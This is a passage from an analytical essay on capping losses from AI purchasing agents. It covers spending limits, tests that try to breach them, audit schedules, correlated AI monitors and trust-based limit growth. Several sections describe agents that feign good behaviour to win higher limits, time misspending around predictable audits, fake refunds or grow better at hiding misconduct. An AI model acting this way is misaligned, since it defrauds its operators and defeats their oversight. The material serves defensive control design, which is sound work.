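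Small increases in a limit also add up. If somebody raises a purchasing agent's $1,000 daily limit by 10% each month for an urgent order and never lowers it, the limit reaches about $9,850 after two years. Each request looks modest beside the current limit, so the reviewer should compare it with the original limit.

A company can make exceptions without losing the bound by giving them their own budget. Suppose the agent may spend an extra $5,000 per quarter with special approval, and each approval expires after one purchase. A period of 60 days can overlap two quarters, so the most the agent could misspend is

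$1,000 × 60 + 2 × $5,000 = $70,000.

Someone other than the person who grants the exceptions should review them. US bank examiners look for a similar arrangement when staff override the system that adds up cash deposits. The FFIEC suggests having a senior manager approve the overrides and reviewing reports on them.

Raising a limit after a period of good behaviour needs just as much care. If an agent has made n orders and none was bad, its rate of bad orders could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard statistical rule with 95% confidence. After 1,000 good orders, that is 0.3%, so an agent that makes ten orders a day could still make a bad one about every 33 days.

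The rule also assumes that the company would have recognised every bad order, and that the agent wasn't behaving well just to get a higher limit.

### Trying to exceed the limit

For a limit to hold under pressure, the operator has to enforce it in a system that the agent can't change. That system has to apply one combined limit to all the agents, accounts and sessions that draw on the same money. The operator then needs to use test accounts to try to exceed the limit.

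In these examples, each purchase may cost up to $200 and the owner's agents may spend $1,000 a day between them, after a full day without spending. The system should refuse the last purchase in every row:

| Attempt | Fault if the purchase goes through |
|---|---|
| One purchase of $201 | The software displays the cap but doesn't enforce it |
| Four purchases of $200, then two of $150 at the same moment | The counter can't handle simultaneous purchases |
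| 21 new sub-agents spend $50 each | The system counts each agent separately |
| Five purchases of $200, a false refund of $200, then one more purchase | The limit relies on the agent's own records |
| One purchase of $50 while the counter is offline | The system approves payments that it can't check |

The operator should also switch off enforcement in a test copy of the system and repeat the same attempts. If the tests still pass, they aren't checking the limit. *Bounded Loops* now includes such a test. With enforcement removed, a run with a two-second limit lasts 60 seconds and the test fails.

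Ordinary purchases must also go through. A system that refused every purchase would pass every test in the table, but staff would soon ask for exceptions.

Tests can still miss a fault if the person who writes them copies an error from the software. A proof in *Bounded Loops* required a loop to reserve less than half its time for a final summary, but the software allowed exactly half. The test of this limit passed because the researchers had taken the expected answer from the software instead of the proof. A reviewer found the error by trying a range of time limits and checking each result against the rule in the proof.

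## How could limits be set to cap the total loss, and at what cost?

Once a company knows that its limits work, it has to decide how high to set them. It can start from the largest loss it will accept and work backwards to an allowance for each agent.

Suppose a company runs 500 purchasing agents and could tolerate losing $1 million. Every 30 days it carries out a complete reconciliation, comparing each payment with an order, a delivery and a fair price. If this always exposes misconduct, no agent can misspend for longer than 30 days, so

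daily allowance = $1,000,000 / (500 × 30) ≈ $67.

The $67 allowance falls to $57 if the reconciliation takes five days and the agents keep working in the meantime, because misconduct that starts just after the cut-off can then continue for 35 days. Without that delay, a ten-day hold on payments would leave only 20 days' spending at risk, so the allowance could rise from $67 to $100.

An agent limited to $67 a day can't buy a $500 printer. The company could let each agent save up to $500 of unused allowance, but then 500 agents could spend $250,000 at once. That leaves $750,000 for the daily allowances, which would fall to $50 per agent.

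The $1 million also covers only one episode of misconduct. A company that restarts the same agents without finding the cause could lose another $1 million the next month.

### When an audit can miss misconduct

No reconciliation finds everything. Suppose each monthly audit has an even chance of catching the misconduct, whatever happened at earlier audits. The chance of surviving five audits is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all 500 agents share a fault and misspend their full $67 a day, the possible losses are:

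| Audits survived | Chance of surviving them | Loss by the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 million |
| 1 | 50% | $2 million |
| 2 | 25% | $3 million |
| 5 | 3% | $6 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $11 million |

The average loss is $2 million, but there is no maximum, so the company can only make a very large loss unlikely. To keep the chance of losing more than $1 million below 1%, it has to set the allowance low enough that losses take seven audit periods to reach $1 million. If each audit catches misconduct half the time, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. This reduces the allowance from $67 a day to less than $10. If each audit caught 90% of misconduct, two audits would bring the chance down to 1%, and the allowance could be $33 a day.

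These figures also assume that each audit is as likely as the first to find misconduct that earlier audits missed. If a tenth of misconduct leaves no trace in the records that auditors use, about 13% of cases remain undetected after five audits, and the share never falls below 10% however many audits follow.

Adding more AI auditors may not help much either. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much random error remains when several monitors with similar faults pool their readings. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of N monitors, as a fraction of one monitor's variance, is

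(1 − ρ) / N + ρ.

With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of its original value, 100 monitors reduce it to 31%, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 30%. An auditor that works from different evidence, such as a count of the paper in the stockroom, would help more than another 90 copies of the same model.

### Lifetime budgets

A lifetime budget of $2,000 for each agent also limits the loss to $1 million, and the company doesn't need to know how long detection takes. An agent that spends $67 a day uses up the budget in a month, while one that spends $20 a day takes 100 days. Reviewers therefore spend most of their time on the agents that handle most of the money.

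Before renewing the budget, a reviewer has to confirm from records the agent can't edit that the company needed each purchase, received it and paid a fair price. If the budget renewed automatically, it would limit only the rate of loss, not the total.

Losses from slow misconduct also accumulate when a careless reviewer keeps renewing agents' budgets. Suppose 500 agents each have a $2,000 budget that is renewed 12 times a year, and each diverts $50 from it every time. Together they take $300,000 a year without any of them exceeding its budget.

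The company can reduce this problem by restoring only the amount the reviewer has verified. If the reviewer can account for $1,950 of the $2,000, the next budget is $1,950. Unexplained payments therefore reduce every later budget, so their total can never exceed $2,000 per agent. Only payments that a reviewer wrongly accepts can push the loss higher. Honest discrepancies also use up the budget, so someone will eventually have to write them off, and the company should limit how much that person can write off in a year.

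### Authority that expires

The company could instead make an agent's authority expire after 30 days unless somebody renews it. At $67 a day, the agent can spend about $2,000 before it stops. The main advantage over a monthly audit is that if the auditor is ill or busy, the agents stop working until somebody reviews them. With a rate limit alone, a missed audit puts another $1 million at risk.

Expiry also suits permissions that have no price, such as access to a website's code. The reviewer has to check how the agent used its access, whether it still needs that access, and whether it still runs on the model and instructions the company approved. Expiry must also end any subscriptions or spending allowances the agent has set up.

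Renewing every agent that has no complaint against it would make the total loss unlimited again, because slow misconduct seldom causes complaints. Renewing all 500 agents on the same day would encourage reviewers to approve them without examining them. If the expiry dates are spread over the month, a reviewer has about 17 agents to examine each day.

### Random audits

An agent that knows when the next audit will happen can plan around it. Nagaraj and Lee compare ways to schedule several monitors that each check equally often. Applied to four auditors who each conduct one audit every 30 days, their results are:

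| Schedule | Longest time without an audit | Can the agent predict the date? |
|---|---|---|
| All four on the same day | 30 days | Yes |
| One every 7.5 days | 7.5 days | Yes |
| One at a random time in each 7.5-day period | 15 days | Only roughly |
| Completely random dates | No fixed maximum | No |

Nagaraj and Lee recommend checking at a random time within each regular period, so that the agent cannot predict the checks but the gap between them still has a maximum. That maximum is twice as long as under a regular schedule, so a company that used it to set the daily allowance would have to halve the allowance to keep the same cap on total loss.

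In their model, the schedule doesn't change the average time needed to gather enough evidence, since the number of checks is the same. Random timing mainly helps when the evidence disappears, as when an agent borrows stock and returns it before the monthly count. An audit of all past payments, by contrast, covers last month's purchases whatever day it takes place.

Auditors can also choose purchases at random. If they check one purchase in 20 regardless of size, an agent gains by making fewer, larger thefts. Monetary-unit sampling, a standard auditing method, avoids this by selecting dollars instead of purchases. Suppose each dollar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and auditors examine any purchase that contains a selected dollar. A $200 purchase then has about a 20% chance of an audit and a $20 purchase about 2%.

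An agent that made entirely false purchases would take an average of $1,000 before an auditor examined one of them, whether it made five purchases of $200 or 50 of $20. An agent that added $5 to each $100 order would take only about $50 before an audit, which would come after about ten orders.

Random audits remove the advantage of small thefts, but only if the auditor recognises a bad purchase when examining it closely. If the auditor misses half of the bad purchases, the average loss doubles. Random audits also don't cap the loss. Even with a perfect auditor, an agent has about a 5% chance of taking $3,000 through false purchases before it is caught. A company could use random audits to reduce the likely loss and a lifetime budget to cap the total.

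### Reviewers' time

The 500 agents can spend $1 million a month between them. If the average purchase is $33, that is about 30,000 purchases. Reconciling all of them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, the work of roughly 16 full-time employees. A random sample of one purchase for every $1,000 spent would contain 1,000 purchases, which two employees could examine even at 20 minutes each.

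Enforcing the limits costs much less. In Ghosh's wallet experiment, the guard typically took 0.16 seconds to check a transaction. Enforcing its conditions on the Ethereum network would add 10 cents to $3 in fees, depending on how busy the network was.

### Honest payments that limits stop

Limits and fraud checks also stop payments that should go through. It is hard to know how often this happens with cards. Victims report fraud, but a customer whose card is declined may just use another one, so the bank may never learn that the payment was legitimate. Many of the figures come from companies that sell payment services or fraud detection, which benefit if wrongful declines look common and expensive.

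According to Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, about one consumer in 15 had a legitimate payment declined over suspected fraud in 2017. The share of payments wrongly declined must have been much smaller, since most consumers make many payments a year. Visa reported in 2026 that wrongful declines at online merchants were still rising even though fraud had fallen for two years in a row.

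Some customers stop using a card after having payments declined. In Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), people who had more than three payments declined on a card were 2.5 times less likely to use it again. The declines may not explain all of that difference, because people with little money in their accounts have more payments declined.

Extra checks can also end a purchase without a bank refusing it. The EMA (2022), a trade association for electronic-money firms, cited card-network data from early 2021, soon after strong authentication became compulsory for European card payments. When banks asked for this authentication, about 22% of browser payments and up to 53% of app payments failed at that step. These failures include stopped frauds and technical faults as well as customers who gave up, so the percentages don't measure wrongful declines.

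As with payment holds, most of the payments that a fraud check stops are honest. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, a French body that monitors payment fraud, puts fraud at 0.0337% of card transactions in 2023. The report illustrates the choice of an alarm threshold with a hypothetical detector that finds 70% of frauds if staff review 20% of orders. At the French fraud rate, staff would review 200,000 of every million payments to find 236 of the 337 frauds, or about 850 reviews per fraud found.

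Actual checks are common too. Broadcom's *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* (2026) covers 2.8 billion transactions that the company's fraud-screening service handled in 2025, of which about 8 million proved fraudulent. The share approved without a challenge rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. If the remaining 40% or so were challenged or refused, there were well over 100 challenges or refusals for every fraud. Most of those customers probably lost only a few seconds, and European rules require many of the challenges whether or not the transaction looks suspicious.

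Delays and refusals can still be worthwhile. The Observatory for the Security of Payment Means reports that French banks stopped €187 million of fraud in 2024, 41% of the total by value, by blocking or delaying suspicious cheques. To judge whether this was worth the inconvenience, we would also need to know how many legitimate cheques the banks held up.

Refusals cause different problems for an agent's operator. An agent doesn't take offence at a refusal and can try again the next day, but if nobody is watching, the work may not get done. The number of refusals also depends on how well the system recognises honest payments. Ghosh's guard passed 183 of 200 honest transactions, but only 155 when market prices drifted away from its reference prices.

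### Balancing useful work against losses

A company that weighs these costs is trying to choose r, the daily allowance, to maximise

value of honest purchases − expected loss

subject to

N × (b + r × D) ≤ tolerable loss.

Suppose each of the 500 agents wants to spend an average of $40 a day on honest purchases, with the amount varying from day to day. If the amounts follow an exponential distribution, an allowance of r lets through a share of the wanted spending equal to 1 − e^(−r/40). Each dollar of honest purchases is worth 20 cents to the company in saved staff time. On any given day, there is a 1% chance that an agent misspends its whole allowance. The expected net gain per agent per day is then

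0.20 × 40 × (1 − e^(−r/40)) − 0.01 × r.

Over 30 days, with no burst allowance, the results for all 500 agents are:

| Daily allowance | Wanted spending let through | Expected net gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 46% | $52,000 | $375,000 |
| $50 | 71% | $78,000 | $750,000 |
| $67 | 81% | $87,000 | $1 million |
| $120 | 95% | $96,000 | $1.8 million |
| $200 | 99% | $89,000 | $3 million |

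Without a ceiling, the best allowance is $120, because beyond that the extra misspending outweighs the extra honest work. The $1 million ceiling lowers the best allowance to $67, which reduces the company's expected gain by about $9,000 a month. The company could keep the $120 allowance by reconciling every 15 days, which would put only $900,000 at risk. This is worthwhile if the second reconciliation each month costs less than $9,000.

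The $120 allowance depends heavily on the estimated 1% chance of misspending. If the true chance is 0.1%, the best allowance without a ceiling is $212, and if the chance is 5%, it is $55. The ceiling permits an allowance of $67 in every case. A company that doesn't trust its estimate therefore has a good reason to set the ceiling separately.

Nagaraj and Lee also treat tolerable loss as a constraint instead of adding it to the other costs. They require the average loss in the worst cases to stay within a set amount, and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe to stay below a fixed figure. No saving elsewhere can make up for breaking the second rule. But both rules depend on probabilities, so neither sets an absolute maximum on the loss.

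Expected losses are also easy to underestimate. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack made harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in their effects, all together. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. The inputs were invented, but the same method could underestimate losses from the purchasing agents if they misbehaved most often when their allowances were highest.

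### Limits that grow with trust

Under a $67 allowance, the company blocks 19% of the honest spending its agents attempt. Raising the limits for agents with good records would allow some of that spending, and an operator that never raises them loses useful work for as long as it runs the agent.

French data on online payments offer some support for lighter checks on payments that look safe. In 2024, domestic payments made through 3-D Secure, the standard system for authenticating online card purchases, had a fraud rate of 0.04% when they skipped strong authentication and 0.06% when they went through it. Banks waive strong authentication for payments they consider low-risk, so the lower rate shows that they chose well but doesn't show that the step is useless. The figures are also little guide to the risk from an agent that behaves well in order to qualify for lighter checks.

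Suppose an agent's limit starts at $67 a day and doubles after each quarter without a recognised problem. If the agent misspends from the start, it can take $2,000 before the first monthly reconciliation. If it waits a year, its limit will be $1,067 a day and it can take $32,000 in a month.

Whether waiting pays depends on how likely the company is to replace the agent in the meantime. An agent that wants to take as much as possible, and expects the next reconciliation to catch it, gains by waiting another quarter if

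chance that it is still in use × growth in its limit > 1.

If the limit doubles every quarter, a misbehaving agent can expect to misspend more by waiting unless the company replaces more than half of its agents each quarter. If the limit grows by only 10% and the company replaces 15% of agents, waiting a quarter multiplies the expected amount by 0.85 × 1.1 ≈ 0.94, so the agent does better by misspending at once. Slow growth therefore removes the incentive to wait, but the largest possible loss still rises with the limit.

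The company can raise some agents' limits without raising the total by lowering others'. It might give 100 agents with long records $200 a day each and the other 400 agents $33 each. Together they can still spend only about $33,000 a day, or $1 million in 30 days. However, a single agent can now take up to $6,000 before a reconciliation, up from $2,000.

It can also raise limits when its checks improve. If it can complete a full reconciliation every ten days, all 500 agents can have a limit of $200 a day within the same $1 million cap. This increase doesn't depend on the agents' past behaviour, so an agent can't earn it by pretending to be trustworthy. An agent's record should count for less after a model update, since it describes the old version.

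### When agents become more capable

More capable agents may be better at hiding misconduct. Nagaraj and Lee's August 2026 paper includes a model in which the cost of detection has to grow with the attacker's capability. If capability grows at a rate g each year, so does the amount of monitoring needed. With a first-year cost of k and a discount rate of i, the total cost of monitoring for ever, in today's money, is

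k / (i − g).

Suppose monitoring costs $50,000 a year now and the discount rate is 10%. The present value of all future monitoring is $500,000 if capability doesn't grow, $1 million if it grows by 5% a year, and $5 million if it grows by 9%. Removing a dangerous ability altogether costs the same however capable the attacker becomes, because the ability is no longer there to use.

The result depends on strong assumptions: capability grows at a constant rate for ever, the monitoring needed grows in exact proportion, and each unit of monitoring always costs the same. If better AI made monitoring cheaper as fast as attackers improved, the company would keep paying $50,000 a year, but Nagaraj and Lee don't model the defender's capability as growing separately.

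The formula also gives no finite cost once g reaches the discount rate, but only because it adds up costs forever. Even if the monitoring needed grew by 50% a year, a company that now pays $50,000 a year would be paying about $169,000 a year in three years' time, which it might well be able to afford.

The comparison also doesn't show that a company should remove abilities instead of monitoring, because the two measures have different purposes in Nagaraj and Lee's model. Monitoring limits harm that the company can reverse, and removal prevents harm that it can't. The cost of prevention that only reduces a danger also grows without limit in their model if more capable attackers keep finding new ways to do harm. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and identify the growth rate of attackers' capability as the main unknown. The model therefore suggests that a fixed monitoring budget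 may buy less protection over time, but it can't be used to determine how much a company should spend.

Limiting an agent's spending is like removing an ability, because an agent allowed $67 a day can't spend $1,000 in a day, however clever it is, unless it finds a way round the limit. But the company chose $67 assuming it would detect misconduct within 30 days. If detection takes 60 days because agents become more capable, the daily allowance has to fall to $33 to keep the same cap on the total loss. A lifetime budget of $2,000 can stay the same, provided reviewers still recognise the misconduct before they renew the budget.
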